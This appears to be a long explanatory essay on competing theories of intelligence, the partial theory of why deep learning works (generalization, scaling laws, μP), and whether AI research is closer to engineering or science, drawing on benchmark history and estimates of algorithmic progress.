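Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not depend on how an agent came by its abilities. An impossibly large table of memorized answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well. They accept this consequence because they care about what a machine can do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defends the measure by arguing that when two agents' goals conflict, the one with the higher score will typically win.

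François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks this leaves out the most important part. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full formula averages over a range of tasks, but the main part of it is a ratio:

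difficulty of the generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Two students who get the same mark in an exam are equally skilled. But if they started with the same knowledge, and one practised on ten past papers and the other on ten thousand, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. He measures knowledge and practice by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his formula exactly either. He also doesn't try to make his measure universal. He thinks tests that compare machines with people should use tasks that people can do, and allow both only the basic knowledge that children have, such as knowledge of objects and counting.

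Neuroscience has its own candidates for a general theory. The best known is the free energy principle, which Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. It starts from the fact that living things survive only within narrow limits, of temperature for instance, so most of what they sense should be unsurprising for a creature of their kind. Surprise here means −ln p, the same formula as a language model's loss, where p is the probability that the creature's internal model gives to what it senses. A brain usually can't calculate surprise, because it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced the sensation. Friston proposes that it reduces a related quantity instead:

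free energy = surprise + error in the belief about causes

The error measures how far the current belief is from the one given by probability theory. Free energy is the sum of surprise and this error. The brain can't calculate the two separately, but it can calculate their sum. Since the error is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise.

Suppose someone hears tapping at a window. Rain and a loose branch were equally likely beforehand, and the chance of such a sound is 90% with rain and 10% with a branch. The overall chance of the sound is therefore 50%, and its surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Free energy is about 1.20 while the listener still considers the two causes equally likely. It falls to 0.69, its minimum, when the listener shifts to 90% for rain, which is the correct belief. Friston explains perception as lowering free energy by changing beliefs. He explains action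 as lowering it by changing what one senses, as when a person who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat.

Critics of Friston's free energy principle ask why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't just sit in a dark, quiet room. Friston answers that people's models of the world lead them to expect food, company and some novelty, so the room would soon become surprising. That may be right, but then most of the explanation comes from the model's expectations, which the principle doesn't supply. Almost any behaviour minimizes surprise under some set of expectations. Friston accepts that experiments could refute particular models of the brain that use the principle, but not the principle itself.

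### What an engineer could build from each

To approximate AIXI, an engineer would train a predictor on as many kinds of environment as possible and then add planning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) argues that the field is already doing something like this. The paper comes mainly from Google DeepMind, and Legg and Hutter co-wrote it. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, since a model that gives the next word a high probability can store it in few bits. Pretraining a network on the internet can therefore count as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's ideal with limited computing power. Other researchers have shown that a good enough predictor could, in principle, do most of what AIXI does. Planning would come from the software around the model and from extra computation when it answers. Reinforcement learning may also teach models to plan implicitly,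 but the paper says it is still unclear how close current systems come to the ideal.

The paper also uses AIXI as the top of a scale, above both AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. The paper doesn't calculate anyone's score and states that it doesn't use the measure literally. It uses the measure as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum that extends far above the human level. It also takes from the theory a limit on how much any learner can get out of its data, because no method makes fewer prediction errors than Solomonoff's on average over all computable environments.

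Genewein and colleagues conclude that their argument lends some support to the idea that current methods can go a long way, but that it is neither complete nor conclusive. I would put it more weakly. Known approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but the argument doesn't establish how much they would need, and the simplest ones need explosive growth in computing power for steady gains. The case therefore depends on having better algorithms, and whether developers already have them is the question in dispute. Genewein and colleagues list learning on the job, very long tasks and robust planning as present weaknesses. They also acknowledge that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't enough on its own to build a combustion engine.

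Someone who followed Chollet would aim for a system that starts with roughly a child's basic knowledge and learns new skills from a few examples. Chollet favours systems that search for short programs to solve each new task. But his definition is a measure of intelligence, and a system with a quite different design could score well on it.

Friston's followers would build a system around a model of the hidden causes of its inputs, and have it revise that model for as long as it runs. It would have no separate reward signal, because its goals would be expectations, such as the expectation of being warm. On this view, keeping a language model's weights fixed while people use it is a serious flaw. But none of the leading systems of 2026 came out of this approach.

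The three accounts therefore conflict on what a system should know at the start, where its goals should come from and when it should stop learning. They are specifications and general principles, still very far from a working system. None of them identifies a network, dataset or training method that would produce AGI, or lets an engineer predict how capable a proposed model will be before training it.

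### One capacity or many?

There may also be no single thing for a theory of intelligence to explain. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views as the ends of a spectrum. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that systems can be ranked by how much of it they have. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of body and environment, with no common scale. Legg and Hutter's formula is clearly realist, since it adds up rewards from completely different environments as if they were measured in the same unit. Oldenburg and colleagues also count Chollet's tests as realist, although his insistence on human tasks and human starting knowledge makes him a less typical case.

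Pluralists often point to animals such as the desert ant, which finds its way home across bare ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks would be far better. Realists answer that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, with different equipment. Pluralists reply that the "same problem" exists only in an outside observer's description. They also cite the octopus, which does much of its neural processing in its arms, as evidence that one can't separate intelligence from the body.

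Pluralism also has a drawback. If each creature's abilities count as intelligent relative to its own niche, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that pluralists talk instead about more specific properties, such as how efficient or dangerous a system is in a given setting.

The two sides interpret GPT-4's results differently. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues took its competence in many fields as a sign of early general intelligence, and its failures as signs of missing components that engineers could add. Pluralists took the competence as pattern matching over a very large amount of text, and the failures as signs of a different kind of system. Oldenburg and colleagues think that more evidence alone won't resolve such disagreements, because they come from prior assumptions about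 what intelligence is.

I think data can settle more than that, because we can test whether abilities come together or separately. The evidence so far is mixed. One training procedure has produced systems that can write software, discuss literature and prove theorems, which would be odd if these abilities had nothing in common. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory on Hendrycks's test, a combination that hardly ever occurs in healthy people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a single general factor, but the pattern needn't hold for machines.

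If realists are right, one discovery might supply whatever knowledge is missing, and some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, expect intelligence to have a fairly simple core. If pluralists are right, developers may have to fill several unrelated gaps, and filling one would be little help in predicting how long the next will take. AGI remains a meaningful goal in either case, because researchers can check whether a system matches people at each of many tasks without combining the results into a single score.

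## Is there a theory of why deep learning works?

None of those accounts explains why training large neural networks by gradient descent has produced such capable systems. This question is narrower than what intelligence is, and researchers have worked on it for decades. Until about 2016, many of them hoped to answer it by extending an existing theory.

### The theory that did not fit

The main puzzle was generalization, which means doing well on examples that the network did not see in training. Classical learning theory sets a limit on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. In the simplest case the learner picks from a fixed list of M models after seeing n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

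error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A short list is safe because a model on it is unlikely to fit the data by luck, but a long enough list will include a model that fits any data. A network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. If it trains on 50,000 images, the last term comes to about 19, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate will stay below 1,900%. Theorists' subtler measures of a network's capacity gave equally useless limits for large networks. Statisticians suspected, though the mathematics didn't prove it, that such a network would memorize its training data and do badly on everything else.

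Large networks did well on new images anyway. One natural explanation was that training only reaches a small, simple subset of the possible settings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained the same network on the true labels and on labels assigned at random.

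| Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True, with two standard aids against memorizing | 100% | 89.05% |
| True, without the aids | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

On ImageNet, a network learned 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection where guessing would get 10% right, memorizing random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true ones, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the experiment.

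Training can therefore reach settings that memorize pure noise, so a restricted range of settings can't explain why the network generalizes. The network that generalized and the one that memorized noise had the same design and training procedure, and differed only in the labels they were trained on. An explanation that ignores the data can't account for why only one of them generalized.

The classical theorems give conditions that guarantee good generalization. They are still true, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that large networks don't meet those conditions. A network can still generalize without the guarantee.

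*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that another long-standing branch of learning theory works perfectly well. That branch replaces the length of the list with the length of the chosen model's description, in a code fixed beforehand. If the description takes C bits, ln M becomes roughly C × ln 2. Memorizing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes at least 166,000 bits, which makes the last term more than 1, so the formula rightly gives no guarantee. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 13,000 bits, its error on new images would be at most about 30 percentage points above its training error. Researchers have obtained meaningful guarantees of this kind for models with billions of parameters.

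I think Wilson is right that the mathematics could explain more than people said, but his bound doesn't answer the main question, which is why gradient descent keeps finding networks that are both accurate and compressible. How simple a model is depends on the code used to describe it, much as AIXI's behaviour depends on the reference machine. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that robustly links the simplicity of individual models to good generalization. Wilson's bound holds for any code chosen in advance, and it applies once someone has found an accurate, compressible network.

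### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is emerging, and they expect it to come from studying the training process. They acknowledge that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They call the emerging theory learning mechanics. Like the branches of physics it is named after, it aims to predict typical behaviour and overall quantities rather than to prove worst-case guarantees. Deep learning is unusually easy to experiment on, because researchers can record every weight at every step of training.

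They cite five kinds of evidence, the first of which is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Suppose a network has just two weights and multiplies them together, and their product u should reach s, the strength of some pattern in the data. If the weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u). Starting from u = 0.001, the network half learns a pattern of strength 4 by time 1.0 and a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.5. A network with a single weight would half learn both by time 0.7. Having more than one layer makes the network learn strong patterns first. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed this in 2014 for whole networks without non-linear functions, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

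Networks also become easier to analyse as their layers become infinitely wide, just as the gas laws come from imagining infinitely many particles. Theorists found two different limits, depending on how they scaled the network's output. In the "lazy" limit, the weights barely move, and the network only learns to recombine the features it started with. In the "rich" limit, it learns new features. The same difference appeared in an experiment where a small network, with 200 hidden units, learned to imitate a network with three. Its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units when its output multiplier was small, but hardly moved when the multiplier was large, although the loss still fell. Much early work studied the lazy limit, which is elegant but leaves out most of what makes deep learning powerful.

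Some measurements of neural network training follow simple laws. For example, when researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays there. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, training is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, because each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops climbing, since the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but not yet why it climbs in realistic networks.

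Theory has also helped explain some hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. For example, if engineers double both the step size and the number of examples per step, and halve the number of steps, plain gradient descent often follows almost the same path. Engineers used this as a rule of thumb, and theorists derived it by treating the randomness in training as a continuous process.

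Finally, very different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that design details matter less than one might expect. Researchers have reported similar convergence in networks' internal representations, but recent work found that the reported convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

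These results make it plausible that deep learning follows laws that researchers could discover. However, each result covers a small part of the subject, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified account of realistic, non-linear networks exists.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known regularity is the scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

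L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data.

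Hoffmann's team also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla with two sets of constants. The second set comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the law.

| | Original constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
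| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the parameters and data | 1.806 | 1.886 |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13.9% for the correct next token. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the computing power and raise that probability to 15.2%. Further scaling could raise it to at most 16.2%.

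Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data for their refit, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla and their other two methods supported that. Justifying the small uncertainty they reported would have taken some 600,000 training runs. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed that these problems arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted law agrees with 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the practical advice holds up well.

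The advice is more secure than the constants. The refit's standard error for B is 1,293, more than half of B's value, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the fitting program's starting points are usually chosen entirely by heuristics. More fundamentally, the constants come from measurement rather than theory, much as Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from observations before Newton explained them. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can reliably predict the exponents α and β from the data and the network's design.

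Even with perfect constants, the formula predicts only average loss, which can hide large changes in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 99%. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0002, too small a change to see in the chart Besiroglu's team used, where they could read losses only to within about 0.01. The formula also covers only pretraining, and much of what current models can do comes from reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering.

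The formula doesn't specify the loss at which a model would count as AGI, so forecasters who start from computing power have to add their own account of how loss relates to ability.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

Hyperparameter transfer is the clearest case of theory changing practice. The best step size depends on the network's width. In one small network, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192. Engineers can find a good step size for a small model by trying many, but nobody can afford to train a frontier model dozens of times.

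The theory of wide networks suggested a solution. Each unit adds up signals from the layer below. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel. But the changes made during training tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up, and a step size that suits a narrow network can be far too large for a wide one. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this by scaling each layer's initial weights and step size according to its width. With Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, making the hidden layers eight times wider means dividing their step size by eight.

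*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, showed how well this could work. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which then beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. Many developers of open models have since adopted variants of μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), by Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, also lists signs of its use at large companies: Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites one of the main μP papers.

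However, μP may not work for the reason its inventors gave. Kosson and colleagues measured how closely the weight updates lined up with the inputs in language models, and found that the theory's assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the step size transferred well because of weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The version of weight decay that works best with μP eventually cancels μP's scaling of the updates. They concluded that μP mainly makes the first steps smaller, and that engineers could get most of the benefit by raising the step size more gradually at the start.

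*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that this transfer works, but only for networks without non-linear functions. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) confirms that transfer works well in practice even though several of the theory's assumptions fail, and treats the reason as an open question. The theory also doesn't directly cover scaling to larger datasets, as *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out, so engineers often fit curves to results from smaller runs instead. The theory led to a valuable technique, which is more than most theories of deep learning have done, but it still doesn't fully explain why the technique works.

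### From training to what the network has learned

A theory of training wouldn't by itself reveal what a particular network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by looking inside trained networks for features (internal signals that stand for something, such as a particular city) and the circuits that combine them. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect each level to help the next.

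Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) makes a start by solving exactly how such features form in a simple linear network. Its main qualitative predictions also hold in more realistic networks, but the exact solution does not. Interpretability research also helps theorists, because it keeps finding mechanisms that they then try to explain.

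### How much could such a theory explain?

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that many people have given up on a theory, and they respond to the usual reasons. To the objection that decades of work have failed to produce one, they reply that the systems most worth studying are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. To the objection that theorists' toy networks are too primitive to explain an LLM, they reply that a partial theory can still be useful, as μP is. Others think the real need is a theory of data, because networks learn whatever structure the data contain. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs one, but say it also needs a theory of how networks learn from data.

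They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. They seem right about oversight, but their first claim looks weaker than it did in April, given the theorems AI systems have proved since.

The most detailed sceptical response is *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer accepts that there will probably be some theory but doubts that it will be useful or broad. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew, and engineers told the reviewer that it hadn't helped them with LLMs. Even μP, the main exception, can be derived from experiments or a toy model. The reviewer also thinks the paper's title is too broad, because learning mechanics could achieve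 everything its supporters hope for and still not explain which algorithms a given network has learned, which the reviewer expects of a theory of deep learning.

A few days later, the same writer partly softened the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. On rereading the work behind μP, the writer found that researchers had spent years building on earlier results and had made predictions that experiments confirmed. But a theory of why large networks generalize, why particular designs work and which features a network will learn was still "far from established".

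I find the complaint about breadth more convincing than the one about usefulness. One major application is respectable for a young theory, but the missing parts matter most for AGI. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same writer compares the field with the physics of the Sun. By the 1930s physicists knew what the Sun was made of and roughly how it produced its energy, although they couldn't say exactly how it would end. Deep learning researchers have found statistical regularities, but they have only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems. A laboratory can use present theory to choose the step size for its next model and estimate the loss, but not to predict what the model will be able to do.

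## Is AI research closer to engineering or to pure research?

A laboratory that can't predict what its next model will do may be ahead of the theory, as engineers have often been, but it may also be relying on habits that nobody has checked. Researchers argued about this publicly at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2017.

### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won a prize for a ten-year-old paper on an older type of learning method. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), meaning that researchers were accumulating tricks that worked but that hardly anyone understood. In a passage quoted in *Google AI Expert*, he pointed out that alchemists made useful discoveries but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service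 but not for systems that affect health care.

Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He likened criticizing the field for its lack of theory to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later explained its limits. He also thought that demanding theory first had already done harm. He said researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although they often worked well, because there was no guarantee that training would reach a good solution.

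Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, answered that the problem was more one of teaching than of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let a newcomer see why a method works. The two men disagreed less than the insult suggests, since both wanted more understanding, but LeCun worried that people would drop good methods while waiting for it.

In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of a system one at a time to see whether it still works. If many admired parts turn out to do little, the charge of alchemy is fair. LeCun's view gains support if the best methods continue to be ones that no theory recommended, with explanations coming later. The attempts to explain training after the fact, described in the previous section, fit his account. But μP, the method for transferring settings from small models to large ones, seems to work for a different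 reason from the one its inventors gave, which is the kind of problem Rahimi worried about.

### Steam, flight, bombs and fusion

LeCun's favourite examples do support him. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Watt patented his improved version in 1769. Only in 1824 did Carnot argue that the temperatures an engine works between limit its efficiency. In modern terms,

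maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. Watt's engines managed only a few per cent. Carnot's theory therefore gave engineers a ceiling and a way to raise it, by using hotter steam. AI developers have no such formula for what a model can do.

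The Wright brothers were closer to today's AI developers. They calculated lift by multiplying the square of the speed, the wing area, a number for the wing's shape and a constant. The accepted constant, 0.005, was about 50% too high, and their 1901 glider lifted much less than they expected. They worked out a value of about 0.0033 from their own measurements and tested some 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They flew in 1903 without the modern theory of lift, which mathematicians were developing in the same decade. Developers who fit a scaling law to small models before training a large one work in much the same way, and they have also had to correct their constants.

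Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a specialist in machine ethics, objected in VentureBeat that this kind of engineering rested on natural science, whereas deep learning started from a metaphor about neurons. He is partly right. Newcomen's engine used atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century, and the Wrights knew which forces an aircraft had to balance. The mathematics of gradient descent is equally well established, but it only describes how to adjust a model's weights, and nobody has a comparable list of what a general intelligence needs.

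Physicists worked out the theory of the atomic bomb before anyone built one. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out. If on average two of them split further nuclei, the number of splits doubles at each step, and about 81 doublings are enough to split a kilogram. If on average fewer than one does, the reaction dies out. Too many neutrons escape from a small piece of uranium, so a bomb needs a minimum amount, called the critical mass. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated it in 1940, before anyone had a visible amount of pure uranium-235. Their figure of about a pound was far too low, since a bare sphere needs around 50 kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry a bomb. By 1945 the physics was so reliable that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first.

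AI resembles the atomic bomb project in its cost and secrecy, but it lacks a comparable theory. No one has calculated a critical mass for AGI, though people sometimes talk about scaling as if there were one.

Fusion power has a good theory but no practical machine. In 1955 John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a fuel must be for fusion to release more energy than it takes, and seventy years later no power station runs on fusion. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The main difficulty in most other reactor designs is keeping a turbulent gas hot for long enough. The designers of ITER, the large international reactor, predicted how well it would hold heat by fitting a power law to data from smaller machines, so even a field with excellent basic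 physics relies on scaling laws.

The formal theories of intelligence are in a similar position to Lawson's criterion for fusion, or a worse one, because engineers can at least measure how far a reactor is from meeting his criterion. But LLMs have an advantage over fusion because customers already pay for imperfect models, which helps to fund the next ones, while a reactor that nearly breaks even sells no electricity.

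Overall, AI looks most like early aviation, except that the Wrights could tell when they had left the ground.

### Studying what one builds

Herbert Simon thought the choice between engineering and science was partly a false one. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he argued that there can be a science of things people design for a purpose. He described an artefact as the meeting point between an inner environment, its parts and their organization, and the outer environment in which it works. An ant's winding path across a beach reflects the shape of the beach more than any complexity in the ant. Likewise, when a well-designed system succeeds, its behaviour mostly reflects the task, and its inner workings show mainly at its limits. If so, a language model's failures may reveal more about how it works than its high scores do.

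Simon and Allen Newell saw building a new machine as an experiment, which describes current AI well. Nguyen adds that AI researchers make the objects they study and can train them directly to score higher on the measures used to judge them. Doctors can't improve treatments that way, for practical and ethical reasons. This difference helps explain how AI can advance so quickly without a mature theory.

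### How benchmarks changed the field

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers to trace how AI research came to work this way. They call AI before the late 1980s a protoscience, in which rival schools had neither a common theory nor tests that could settle their disputes. DARPA, the American military research agency, gave a few leading professors large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they went by how confident a speaker seemed and how other researchers reacted.

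In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed speech recognition competitions. The program with the highest accuracy on unseen recordings would win the grant, and all competitors would have to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily the next year against more teams.

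Such contests became known as benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists their four parts: something to predict, a dataset split into training and test examples, a way of scoring, and a public ranking. Benchmarks let everyone see which method was ahead, and researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence was. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

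For about 25 years, several families of methods competed on fairly equal terms. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten points below its rivals'. It had nearly the same design as a network LeCun built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000, and it trained on graphics chips. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on other methods stagnated. Technology companies had the data and the chips, and found that enlarging networks was the safest way to raise scores. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

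Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, which, like a farm with a single crop, is highly productive but gives up variety. In one of their examples, early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded programs that learned from little data. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these plots, removing much of the incentive to improve sample efficiency, which Bach and Chollet consider central to intelligence.

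The history shows that scaling crowded out other approaches, but not that they would have done better with the same money. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the other methods couldn't make equally good use of graphics chips and large datasets, which was a sensible reason to drop them. They also think the field's success challenges the common belief that science needs free exploration to advance. Work on commercial tasks brought AI closer to its original goal than decades of theorizing about the mind had.

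*Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas over scores. It notes that the choice of test can change which method wins, and that random differences between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. Some small reported improvements may therefore not be real.

### Where the gains came from

A field built around benchmarks should be good at producing small improvements, but its loss of exploration matters more if progress came from rare ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of the two had mostly driven progress. They tried to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

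They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computing power the old method needs ÷ computing power the new method needs, for the same performance

They first ran the kind of experiment Rahimi had called for. They started from a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, and swapped individual components for alternatives, including older versions. Most of the modern components gave less than a 2-fold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the move to the Transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

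Next they compared the Transformer with its predecessor at several sizes. The predecessor, the LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can relate each word directly to all the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 at a fairly high loss, 29 at a lower one, and about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017. The other components they tested showed hardly any such growth. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gave these figures:

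| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the smaller changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two large changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Ho's estimate is about 6.5 times as large as 3,360, and better data or many small uncounted improvements might explain the difference.

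Going by these figures, each tenfold increase in computing power roughly doubled the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore continue for years after 2017 without any new idea, because developers trained larger models. The measured rate also depends on which models are compared. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as computing budgets grow, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at about twofold. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% may therefore be assuming a series of new discoveries when none are being made.

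These results support both sides of the alchemy dispute. Many of the field's standard tricks add little efficiency, as Rahimi might have suspected, although some make training more stable. LeCun can point out that the largest gain came from a design that nobody derived from a theory. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, attributed the success of some later refinements to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation.

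The numbers are much less certain than the general pattern. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. Gundlach's team varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way, and the two large changes still made up most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on data quality, and their analysis stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning and long reasoning became major sources of progress. They cite another estimate that the shift to reasoning models added a further factor of ten.

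*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts as conclusive the finding that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale. The experiments were too small to be conclusive, but if the finding holds, better algorithms will bring large gains only to those with enough computing power to use them.

### Who is paying for new ideas?

Laboratories seem to believe they need both ideas and scale. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2025 that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that AGI would probably require both. This split is rough, because much of the work doesn't fall clearly on either side. Finding out how to train a larger model reliably, for example, is research that serves scaling.

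Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because they could be fairly sure of getting something for their money, but it led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, so he expected another age of research, this time with much bigger computers.

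Sutskever's timing looks doubtful because models developed largely from established methods improved enormously in 2026. But his periods are hard to test. When Patel asked what companies were scaling now, Sutskever said they had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and that it was becoming unclear whether finding a better way to use computing power counts as scaling. By Gundlach's measure, the most important idea of the first age of research gained most of its value during the age of scaling.

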